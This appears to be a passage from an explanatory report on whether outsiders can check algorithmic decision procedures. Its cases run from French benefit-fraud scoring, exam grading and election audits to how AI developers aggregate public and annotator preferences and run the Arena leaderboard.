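In France, outsiders obtained actual code and ran it. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, pays family, housing and minimum-income benefits. It gives each household it pays a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the risk that the household has been overpaid. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can include a home visit and a search through bank statements.

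La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, requested the code under the law on access to government documents. CNAF refused to release the version it was using, saying that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. But it provided two older versions, which it had used between 2010 and 2018.

The method was simple enough to test without special data. The program added or subtracted points for each of several dozen characteristics and converted the total into a score. The campaigners invented typical households, ran them through the code and compared their scores. In 2023 they reported that a household's score rose if it had a low income, received minimum-income support, lived in a poor neighbourhood or spent much of its income on rent. The score also rose for some disabled people who worked while receiving a disability allowance. The newspaper Le Monde and the investigative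 group Lighthouse Reports examined the system separately and reached similar conclusions.

The code could show whose score went up but not whether those people had received more overpayments. CNAF argued that it was looking for mistakes as well as fraud, and that people with unstable incomes and complicated benefits make more mistakes. CNAF may well be right. If so, the campaigners' objection is that a system that predicts errors accurately can still subject poor and disabled people to far more intrusive checks than others, and reading more code will not settle whether that is acceptable.

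In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, with La Quadrature du Net's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024). They objected to the extent of the surveillance and to discrimination. By early 2026, ten more had joined them, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

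On 15 January 2026 CNAF released the code of its current model. La Quadrature du Net welcomed this in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) but gave more attention to an internal CNAF study from 2025, which the coalition had obtained and sent to the court. The group says the study recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. CNAF could use information about real recipients in the study, while the campaigners had relied on invented households.

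La Quadrature du Net pointed out in its reply that, five days after publishing the code, CNAF was still arguing in court that the current code had to stay secret. CNAF had started using a new model that month, but the lawsuit concerned a decision made under its predecessor, the 2018 model. The campaigners requested the 2018 model's code on 28 January and had received no answer when La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed its reply. At that point they had the code from before 2018 and the code from 2026, but not the 2018 code at issue in the lawsuit.

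The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. Solidaires (2026), a group of trade unions in the coalition, said in January that written arguments would close that month and that it expected a public hearing in the spring.

### Would openness help people cheat?

The most common objection to disclosure, and CNAF's reason for secrecy, is that people who know how an algorithm judges them may change what it measures without changing what it is meant to detect. For example, if employers revealed that their hiring tool prefers applications containing the word "leadership", applicants would add the word, and it would no longer help employers tell them apart.

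Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that people can game an algorithm in far fewer situations than companies and governments suggest, even when disclosure is extensive. They propose examining three things:

- how closely the measure is tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know;
- how easily people can change it;
- whether their changes lead to wrong decisions.

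The word "leadership" fails on all of them. A practical programming test does much better, because an applicant who finds out about it and learns to program becomes a better candidate. Nobody is likely to move to a richer neighbourhood or give up a disability allowance to lower a CNAF score. Someone could lie about their income, but they would have a reason to do that anyway, and CNAF can check what they report against tax records.

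Organisations also have their own reasons for secrecy. A measure that people can easily game is often a poor one. A hiring tool that looks for the word "leadership" rejects good managers who don't use it, even if the procedure is never published. Secrecy keeps the tool working as before, but it also hides those mistakes and saves the employer the cost of finding a better one. Cofone and Strandburg therefore don't think an organisation's preference for secrecy is a good guide to what would benefit society.

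*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, a 2020 theoretical paper, models firms and the people they assess. It identifies a broad set of conditions in which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm, and finds that publication can make the algorithm's predictions more accurate. The people assessed are not always better off, since they may have to put effort into what the firm says it rewards.

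The objection is much stronger when people can easily change what is measured and no better measure exists. If a tax office announced that it checked only people who claimed more than €5,000 in expenses, it would receive many claims for €4,999. Spam filters and the systems that look for coordinated accounts on Community Notes have the same problem. In such cases an organisation can publish the general method and withhold the exact thresholds, or show them only to auditors and approved researchers. Retired versions are usually safer to release, and CNAF more or less did this at first, but people affected by the current version then have to wait years to see it.

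Organisations can also game a disclosure law. Local Law 144 requires one kind of number, an impact ratio, and 0.8 is widely known in the industry as the threshold. An employer can look for data that produces a better ratio, or stop publishing when the ratio is bad. Gerchick and colleagues recommend standard formats and a permanent public archive, partly because these would make such choices easier to spot.

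People can change their votes and ratings with almost no effort, so aggregation procedures should be very easy to game by Cofone and Strandburg's second test. The Boston parents did game their city's rule. But secrecy would hardly have helped, because parents could work out the rule by comparing what had happened to their children, and families who didn't know other parents would have been even worse off. Boston could safely explain its later rule, deferred acceptance, to everyone, because families had nothing to gain by gaming it.

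## What happens after someone finds a bad outcome?

A person who finds a bad outcome still has to prove it, get a hearing from someone with power over the procedure, and obtain a remedy. Critics succeeded in Oakland, where a judge declared the right winner, in Germany, where a court struck down an electoral law, and in Switzerland, where Swiss Post held back its voting system. In all three cases they had evidence that other people could check, but many people who notice a problem don't have such evidence.

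### Proof that other people can check

A voter whose ballot-marking device prints the wrong name cannot show that the machine was at fault, as Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) explain in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*. By the time she is holding the paper, the touchscreen usually no longer shows her choices. Even if the manufacturer kept them on the screen, hacked software could change them to match the paper. Nobody else saw what she touched, and filming herself would be illegal in most places. A poll worker can give her a new ballot but can't tell whether she or the machine made the mistake.

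Appel and colleagues define two properties that a voting system needs:

- It is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy.
- It is defensible if, whenever the announced outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is correct, even if some of the software malfunctioned.

Contestability protects people with a true complaint from officials who dismiss it, and defensibility protects a correct result from false complaints. Ballot-marking devices have neither property. An inspection might show that somebody had hacked a machine, but it can't prove that nobody had. Even if everyone accepted that the machines had altered votes, the printed ballots would not show who had really won, so the only remedy would be a new election. Hand-marked ballots have both properties, provided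 that officials guard them properly and audit the count. The voters made the marks themselves, so a recount in front of witnesses can confirm or correct the result.

A Community Notes contributor whose rating is missing from X's published files can't prove she made it. X could solve this by sending contributors a digitally signed receipt for every rating. Election offices can't simply copy the idea, because a receipt showing how someone voted would make it easy to sell votes or bully people into voting a certain way.

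Neither property helps with an emergent effect, such as the split vote over the playground, because nobody disputes the votes or the count.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compares 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged decisions involving algorithms. Most were American, and the cases covered areas such as jobs, housing, credit, benefits and policing. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a court ruling for the claimants, or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

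| Claimants' access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

Claimants with full access had the system's inputs and outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Those with partial access had only some of this information, such as rejection rates for different age groups.

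Stewart describes two gates that a claimant must pass. The procedural gate is obtaining evidence. Eric Loomis failed at this gate in 2016, when he challenged a risk score that had influenced his prison sentence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of the score even though he couldn't examine how the software had weighed the information about him. The doctrinal gate is whether the law recognises the complaint. All six failures in the top row were cases against online platforms, and Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from many claims over what their users post. Excluding those six, nearly everyone who had evidence succeeded.

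Explanations seem to have mattered much less than evidence. Four claimants received a detailed explanation of the decision but no evidence they could test, and all four lost. Among claimants who had such evidence, 34 of 36 won with a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 won without one.

Stewart presents the 9% and 97% success rates as a description of where cases fail, not as an estimate of what would happen if everyone had evidence. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and people drop cases when the evidence shows nothing wrong, so neither kind appears among the failures. A judge may also, as Stewart notes, be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

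The classification adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they could say only that it was biased. People with specific claims would probably do better whatever their access. One researcher classified every case, and the main text lists three of the failures as having evidence, but the database at the end does not. Reclassifying them would hardly change the percentages. However, the bottom row has only 11 resolved cases, so its 9% is a single success, in 2021, when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

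Stewart proposes a right to test a decision without going to court. Somebody rejected by hiring software could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application, changing a name or a graduation year, and use any suspicious difference in the results as grounds for an appeal. Anyone can already run this kind of experiment on an election if the ballots are published, as mathematicians did in Alaska.

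### How England calculated exam grades in 2020

Stewart lists the 2020 campaign against England's exam grades as a success with full access to evidence. Critics had the full method by the end, but the order of events makes it doubtful that having it was why the campaign succeeded.

The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got in each subject and to rank the students. The estimates were generous. If Ofqual had used them, the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year. Students with stricter teachers would also have lost out. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the formula it used instead, which worked roughly like this:

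1. For each subject at each school, it started with the grades that students there had received in previous years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose 20 students at a school take chemistry. In the past, 10% of the school's chemistry students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and this year's group has a similar record. The formula gives the school two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third gets a B even if her teachers are sure she deserves an A. The student ranked first can't get an A*, because nobody at the school got one before. For classes with fewer than 15 students, the formula gave more weight to the teachers' estimates, so generous estimates raised grades more in small classes.

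This emergent effect was known before the results came out. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) had been warning Ofqual since April that rankings were uncertain, especially in the middle, and that a school's results might vary too much from year to year to be relied on so heavily. In July, according to Schools Week, a study by SchoolDash found that thousands of pupils at rapidly improving schools could lose out. A week before the results, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) mentioned the possible effect on very able students at schools with weaker records and said their schools could appeal. Hansard's *Education* (2020) records a member of the House of Lords saying that, two weeks before the results, Cambridge Assessment had also warned ministers and Ofqual of serious flaws.

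These critics were working from a general description, which Ofqual had published in more detail on 21 July. Dickens's *5 ways MPs believe this year's grading system can be made fairer* reports that MPs on the Education Committee wanted the whole model published immediately. In a letter to the committee on 6 August, Ofqual (2020) declined to publish it before results day, because students might learn their grades early or wrongly think they had. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) supported the delay, partly because several organisations might recreate the models and publish conflicting results.

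The watchdog also worried that publication could influence the teachers' estimates. That was a good reason for secrecy until teachers submitted them in early June. The Royal Statistical Society argued that nobody could have gamed the formula after that, and that people should be able to judge whether a procedure is fair before they know whom it will affect.

The society had also offered Ofqual two statisticians as advisers, but they did not join. The society objected to a confidentiality agreement that it believed would stop them from commenting on the final model for years. Ofqual's chair replied that the agreement covered only confidential information, according to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*.

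### Why Ofqual withdrew the grades

Ofqual published its technical report on 13 August, the day students received their A-level results. The core of the formula starts on page 85. Students could spot a bad result without reading the formula, by comparing their grades with what they and their teachers had expected. Some marched from Downing Street to the Department for Education. The following week, Ofqual replaced the calculated grades with teachers' estimates, except where the calculated grade was higher.

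There had been little time to study the report. The Royal Statistical Society had made only an "initial examination" of the algorithm when it asked for an official review on 14 August. Ofqual did not release its code until December, months after it had stopped using the grades. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* says the approach "did not command public confidence" and doesn't mention anyone finding an error.

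In the report, 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teachers' estimate, and Ofqual had found no evidence of bias against particular groups. But a student who expected an A and got a B was "within one grade" and could still lose a university place. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) notes that the regulators had mostly checked results for large groups, leaving individual mistakes to the appeals process. It also found that gaps between groups had not widened, but that a key cause of the anger was many people's belief that the system had disadvantaged poorer students.

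Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models but also reissued grades based on teachers' estimates. This makes it less likely that some detail in Ofqual's report was decisive. The main cause was probably the visible outcomes, which created political pressure that the earlier warnings had not. Publication may have helped indirectly, because specialist journalists had been asking the Royal Statistical Society about the July description for weeks and had an explanation ready when the grades came out.

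This bad outcome was unusually easy to see because everyone affected got the result on the same day, could compare it with what they had expected, and knew others in the same position. People misled by a post on X have none of these advantages, since most never learn that a correct note stayed hidden.

The remedy was also crude. It raised the grades of students whom the formula had treated unfairly, but brought back the generous estimates that Ofqual had been trying to correct. Students whose teachers had been strict were again at a disadvantage. If Ofqual had acted on the criticisms in July, it would have had a few weeks to improve the formula rather than having to abandon it within days.

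### A false alarm in Bolivia

Public pressure can also overturn a result that nobody has shown to be wrong. In October 2019, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, was seeking a fourth term and needed a ten-point lead to avoid a second round. On election night, with about 83% of polling tables counted, officials announced that he was 7.87 points ahead. They published no new figures for nearly 24 hours, and when they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points.

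The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in the trend. In its preliminary audit on 10 November, the OAS raised several concerns, including a "highly unlikely trend" in the last 5% of the vote. Morales agreed to a new election, but within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. In its final audit in December, the OAS described "a massive and unexplainable surge" at the end of the count.

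Anyone could examine the figures, because the electoral tribunal's data for individual polling tables were public. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud*, found innocent explanations for Morales's rising share of the later-counted votes. Bolivia chooses poll workers at random from the voters at each table, so where voters have less schooling, the poll workers usually do too, and they take slightly longer to count. Voters with less schooling also favoured Morales. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a table from 36% of the way through the count to 46%, so small differences in speed could produce a strong trend.

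The surge came from how the OAS drew its graph. It smoothed the data by averaging nearby points, separately on each side of the 95% mark. Suppose Morales's share rises by one point per batch of votes, from 50 to 53 in the four batches before the mark and from 54 to 57 in the four after it. The averages are 51.5 and 55.5, so a steady climb looks like a jump of four points. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared.

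A second graph, based on the slower official count, contained a simpler mistake. The OAS had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. David Rosnick, a researcher following the dispute, noticed this only after the OAS posted its files in response to a draft of the rebuttal. Outsiders could question the OAS's conclusion using the public vote data, but they also needed its files to find this mistake.

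Not everyone accepted the rebuttal. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defends the finding of a late shift, using the tribunal's data. The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover proposed other statistical tests, which they believed showed fraud. Rosnick (2022) tried their methods on invented election data that contained no fraud and reliably got false findings of fraud. None of this proves that the election was clean. Idrobo and colleagues argue only that the pattern in the late count was not evidence of fraud.

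Idrobo and colleagues published their analysis on 1 July 2020, nearly eight months after Morales resigned. He had other problems, including anger that he was running after voters had refused to lift the limit on presidential terms. But his opponents had cited the OAS when they demanded that he resign, and a later correction could not undo the resignation. Years afterwards, Bolivian prosecutors working with international experts attributed the missing day of results to a series of technical errors that had interrupted the count.

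Appel and colleagues' definition of a defensible system sets no time limit, but defending a result after the president has fled does little to help him. Bolivian officials could at least have explained the interruption on election night and kept publishing what they knew. Accusers can help too, by releasing their code along with their conclusions. Escobari and Hoover published a new version of their argument in 2024 and shared their source data, but not their code or final dataset. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez could not reproduce the results, as they report in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024).

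## What could outsiders catch in the way AI developers combine people's judgements?

AI developers ask members of the public which principles a model should follow, pay annotators to choose the better of two answers, and compete on a leaderboard where visitors vote for the models they prefer. Anthropic has said that its public consultation increased accountability, and the leaderboard's operator says that anyone can audit its rankings. Outsiders can check some steps of these procedures very well and others hardly at all.

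### How a public vote became a set of principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations used the answers.

| Step | What happened | What outsiders can check |
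|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A survey company found 1,002 adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region | Only the description |
| Voting | Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes | The data, without names |
| Moderation | Staff cut the statements to 275 | The criteria, but applying them took judgement |
| Scoring | A formula picked the statements with the broadest support | The whole calculation |
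| Editing | Staff merged statements and reworded them as instructions | The text before and after |
| Training | Anthropic trained a model on the result | Only the reported tests |

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The software sorted participants into two opinion groups based on how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second group that did.

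Suppose the larger group makes up 70% of participants. If 99% of that group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 90% support overall. Its score is 0.99 × 0.70, or 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group supports has only 86% support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in. Like the formula behind Community Notes, this one gives more weight to agreement between groups than to total support.

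The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not on the votes, because they thought a list of similar length was more likely to work in training. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the top-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They published the votes and the code they used, so anyone can see which statements a different cut-off would have let in.

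Recomputing the results can't show whether the staff used their discretion well. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason is sensible, but the removal also discarded a view about what AI should do. They merged similar statements so that no idea would count twice, although the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's own constitution. If moderators removed a statement before many people had voted on it, nobody can tell how it would have scored.

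The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, and the two did about equally well on language and maths. But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

They also found an effect that nobody could have seen by reading the principles. Although a representative sample of Americans had written the public constitution, the resulting model's answers to opinion questions matched those of Americans in every political group less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this happened because the public wanted an impartial AI, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. They could discover the effect only by comparing the two models.

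Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) says the method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". The claims about representation and transparency are reasonable, but voting on statements gave participants no way to hold Anthropic to account in Bovens's sense.

### When a model checks the public's answers against the rules

OpenAI used public input to revise its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses for each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices.

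OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, the two rankings differed on slightly more than one of the six pairs in each set of four responses, on average, whereas random rankings would differ on three. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

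The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the Spec differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced it. The ranker may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had already learned what people like. Because OpenAI released the public's input as well as the Spec, outsiders could ask a different model, or a panel of people, to rank the responses by the Spec and check whether the figure stays close to 80%.

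OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested amendments and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model judged whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

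OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers considered the company's safety policy, changes it was already planning, and risks such as mass political manipulation. Participants had judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to think about the effects of a model giving the same answer to millions of people. Reviewers were right to consider those effects, but outsiders could not see how they weighed them against what the public had said.

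OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the study. Asking them would have been an easy check. A participant who had ranked a blunt answer above a cautious one could have said whether the new rule captured her reason, or whether she had just found the cautious answer too long.

### Why an answer that most people prefer can lose

Developers also use human judgements in a more routine kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

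Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted share of people who prefer A is:

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. It treats disagreement as random noise around a shared taste. When people really want different things, fitting the scores also determines whose preferences prevail.

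Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, if there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model is free to give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to each rival, added up over all the rivals.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

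| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but the reward model ranks B first. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these preferences are 0 for A, about 0.305 for B and about −1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't match all three comparisons, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

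B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. A Borda count tends to favour answers that almost everyone finds acceptable, though critics object that this rewards blandness.

The result is harder to defend if C is just a wordier version of B. Everyone ranks the two next to each other, as they would near-copies. A would have beaten B by 60% to 40% if annotators had compared only those two, but adding a worse copy of B makes B the winner. The candidate answers usually come from a language model, which often produces several variants of the same answer, so the result can depend on how many variants are in the sample.

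A small change in how the developer prepares the data can reverse the result again. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. A then wins both its comparisons and comes first under what voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A company could truthfully say "we train on human preferences" whether its procedure ranked A or B first.

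The last stage of training can magnify a small difference in scores. In the standard formula, a setting called β controls how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, after training it will give B more often than A by a factor of e^(0.305β), which is about 21 when β is 10.

Real reward models are trained on only a few comparisons per prompt and have to generalise from one prompt to another, so the match with a Borda count is only approximate. To find out which answer wins in a particular system, an outsider would need the annotators' choices, the answers they compared and how the developer processed the data. Developers rarely publish all of this for their main models.

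Averaging can be just as misleading. Suppose two groups want a system to rank items by opposite standards, so that one gives a feature a weight of +1 and the other gives it −1. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of people, the average weight is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. Because that is positive, the system ranks everything exactly as the majority wants, as if the minority had not been consulted. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the directions of people's weights instead. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the items, each group then agrees with at least its proportional share of the comparisons. On three real datasets, people's views were so similar that every method tested did well. The methods differed greatly only when the researchers selected more divided groups of people.

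Publishing one such rule also does not cover many other decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list several development decisions in which affected people could have a say, including what data to collect and whether to build the system at all. They note that a few decision-makers usually settle these questions.

### What a leaderboard's public votes did not show

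Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores. Developers and journalists follow the ranking closely.

Arena has released some of its votes, and outsiders have used them to test how secure first place is. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated each vote's influence, because trying every combination of votes would take far too long. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a historical file of 57,477 votes, removing two changed the leader. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

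This shows that the top two models were practically tied, and that a reader shouldn't make much of which came first. It doesn't suggest that anyone cheated, because the two votes may have been honest. People can also inspect the two decisive comparisons in the released votes, but they can't find out who cast those votes or why.

The leaderboard's best-known problems came to light in other ways. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that Meta's public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to suit human preferences. The operator also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public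 version to the site. The votes were genuine and apparently counted correctly, but people had voted on a version that Meta hadn't released to the public.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing which to release. Between January and March, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site and worked out who had made the anonymous models. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from university laboratories. No one could have learned this from the published scores, because they left out the versions companies had withdrawn.

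A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored in between. A company could publish the 1,069 without disclosing the 1,052.

They also found that the site had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models by hardly ever showing them to voters, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and wrote that they had started the study after noticing how rarely the site showed one of Cohere's models.

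Arena disputed much of the study in a published reply. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also said, correctly, that the margins of error of the two identical submissions overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only the better score still benefits from that noise.

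Arena argued more convincingly that the benefit fades, because votes cast after a model's release aren't affected by the earlier luck, so the score drifts back towards its proper level. Arena calculated that choosing the best of 50 tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes came in. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* had suggested gains of 50 points or more from 10 to 20 versions. Arena replied that this figure depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. Both sides may be right about different cases, since the scores of identical models differ only by luck, while a set of different models also includes some that are really better at pleasing voters.

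### What the operator changed

In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release, and removing the label once enough new votes had come in. Arena had originally planned to use the label only when a company had tested more than ten versions at once. That same month, it also began filtering out votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

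Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, Arena promises a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several versions privately, and Arena shares those results only with the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time. Outsiders could repeat the researchers' count of anonymous models by visiting the site often enough, but they couldn't see those models' scores.

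Outsiders can only partly check Arena's leaderboard, although its policy says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Arena has published the code that calculates the rankings, but only what the policy calls "a fraction" of the votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code, includes an example that uses 140,000 votes from July 2025. By about that time the site had collected more than three million, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. An outsider can confirm that the code works and reconstruct an old ranking from a sample, but would need all of today's votes to check today's ranking. X does provide the equivalent data for Community Notes.

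Arena has found some faults itself. In May 2026 it started counting votes from conversations that began with one model and that the site then turned into a comparison of two. It noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that they favoured models made by the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a correction for each bias and explained both in the changelog. A reader of the voting rule could hardly have predicted the second bias, but anyone with the votes and the preceding conversations could have looked for it.

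In June 2026 Arena launched a newer leaderboard that ranks AI agents partly by how they behave while carrying out tasks. In October it changed how it measures whether agents use typed computer commands reliably. A language model now judges whether a failed command was the agent's fault, because the previous fixed rules sometimes counted correct tests as failures. The new method is probably more accurate, but outsiders who disagree with a score now have to dispute the model's judgement instead of pointing to a faulty rule.

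### What if the model also chooses the rule?

People increasingly ask language models to make group decisions, such as where to eat. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what three models do when reasonable rules for combining preferences give different answers. In one case, two people rated five options from 0 to 10. They gave option C a 1 and a 9, and both gave option D a 4. C has the highest total, 10 against D's 8, but D is best for whoever ends up less satisfied.

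When the request didn't mention how to combine the ratings, the models still recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of such cases. With invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total 96% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 59% and Claude Sonnet 5 44%. With real film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 56% and Claude's to 27%. When Du repeated a request, the models changed their recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases.

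A procedure like this has no published rule to check against. If someone repeats the request and gets a different answer, they can't tell whether the first answer was a mistake or normal variation. The model's explanation may not help much, because it might be different next time.

This problem is easy to solve. When Du told the models which rule to use, they applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. Two people can check a sum of ratings for themselves. When users said they wanted to decide how to combine their preferences, the models nearly always set out what each approach would lead to and asked the users to choose.

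### Designing a procedure so that people can check it

In a large online debate, nobody can read every argument before voting, so software has to choose which ones each person sees. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that voters should be able to reproduce that choice themselves. Their proposed rule uses only the number of people who endorsed each argument and public links showing which arguments support or rebut others, not the arguments' wording. Voters can adjust how much the links count.

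The same public data and settings always produce the same list. A voter who thinks the software has buried her side's arguments can repeat the calculation and point to either a wrong endorsement or a setting she disagrees with. She couldn't do this with a ranking system that learned its criteria from people's behaviour.

Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations to measure how much this openness would worsen the lists. The lists' coverage of the available reasons was only about 3.5 percentage points below an upper limit for any method, including secret ones. But when every simulated argument gave proper reasons, a random list covered about as many, so the small gap is only weak evidence for the rule. The rule did better than a random list at putting a wide range of reasons near the top, and also covered more reasons when some arguments gave none.

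The published rule could still be manipulated. When a group flooded the debate with similar arguments, coverage fell from 81% to 34%. Coverage still fell to 44% in a version that accounted for how many different authors had created the links. All the voters were simulated, so nobody yet knows whether real voters would check their lists or adjust the settings.

As with Community Notes, recomputing a result proves little if the operator has left out some of the data. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest running the system on a network where participants keep their own copies of the data and calculate their lists themselves.

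### Which faults could an outsider detect today?

The answers below assume an outsider with the right skills and plenty of time, but no help from the company.

| Procedure | Execution error | Emergent effect | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | Yes in the scoring, no in the training | Yes in the choice of statements, but not in the model without access to it | Rarely |
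| OpenAI's collective alignment | Partly, by ranking the responses again | Partly, by looking for groups that the average hides | An unbalanced sample, but probably not false answers |
| Ordinary preference training | No | In theory, but not for a particular model | No |
| Arena's voting leaderboard | Only in rankings based on released votes | Yes, with released votes | Sometimes, by watching the live site |
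| A language model choosing its own rule | No, because there is no fixed rule | Yes, by repeating many requests | Only by people who know what they asked for |

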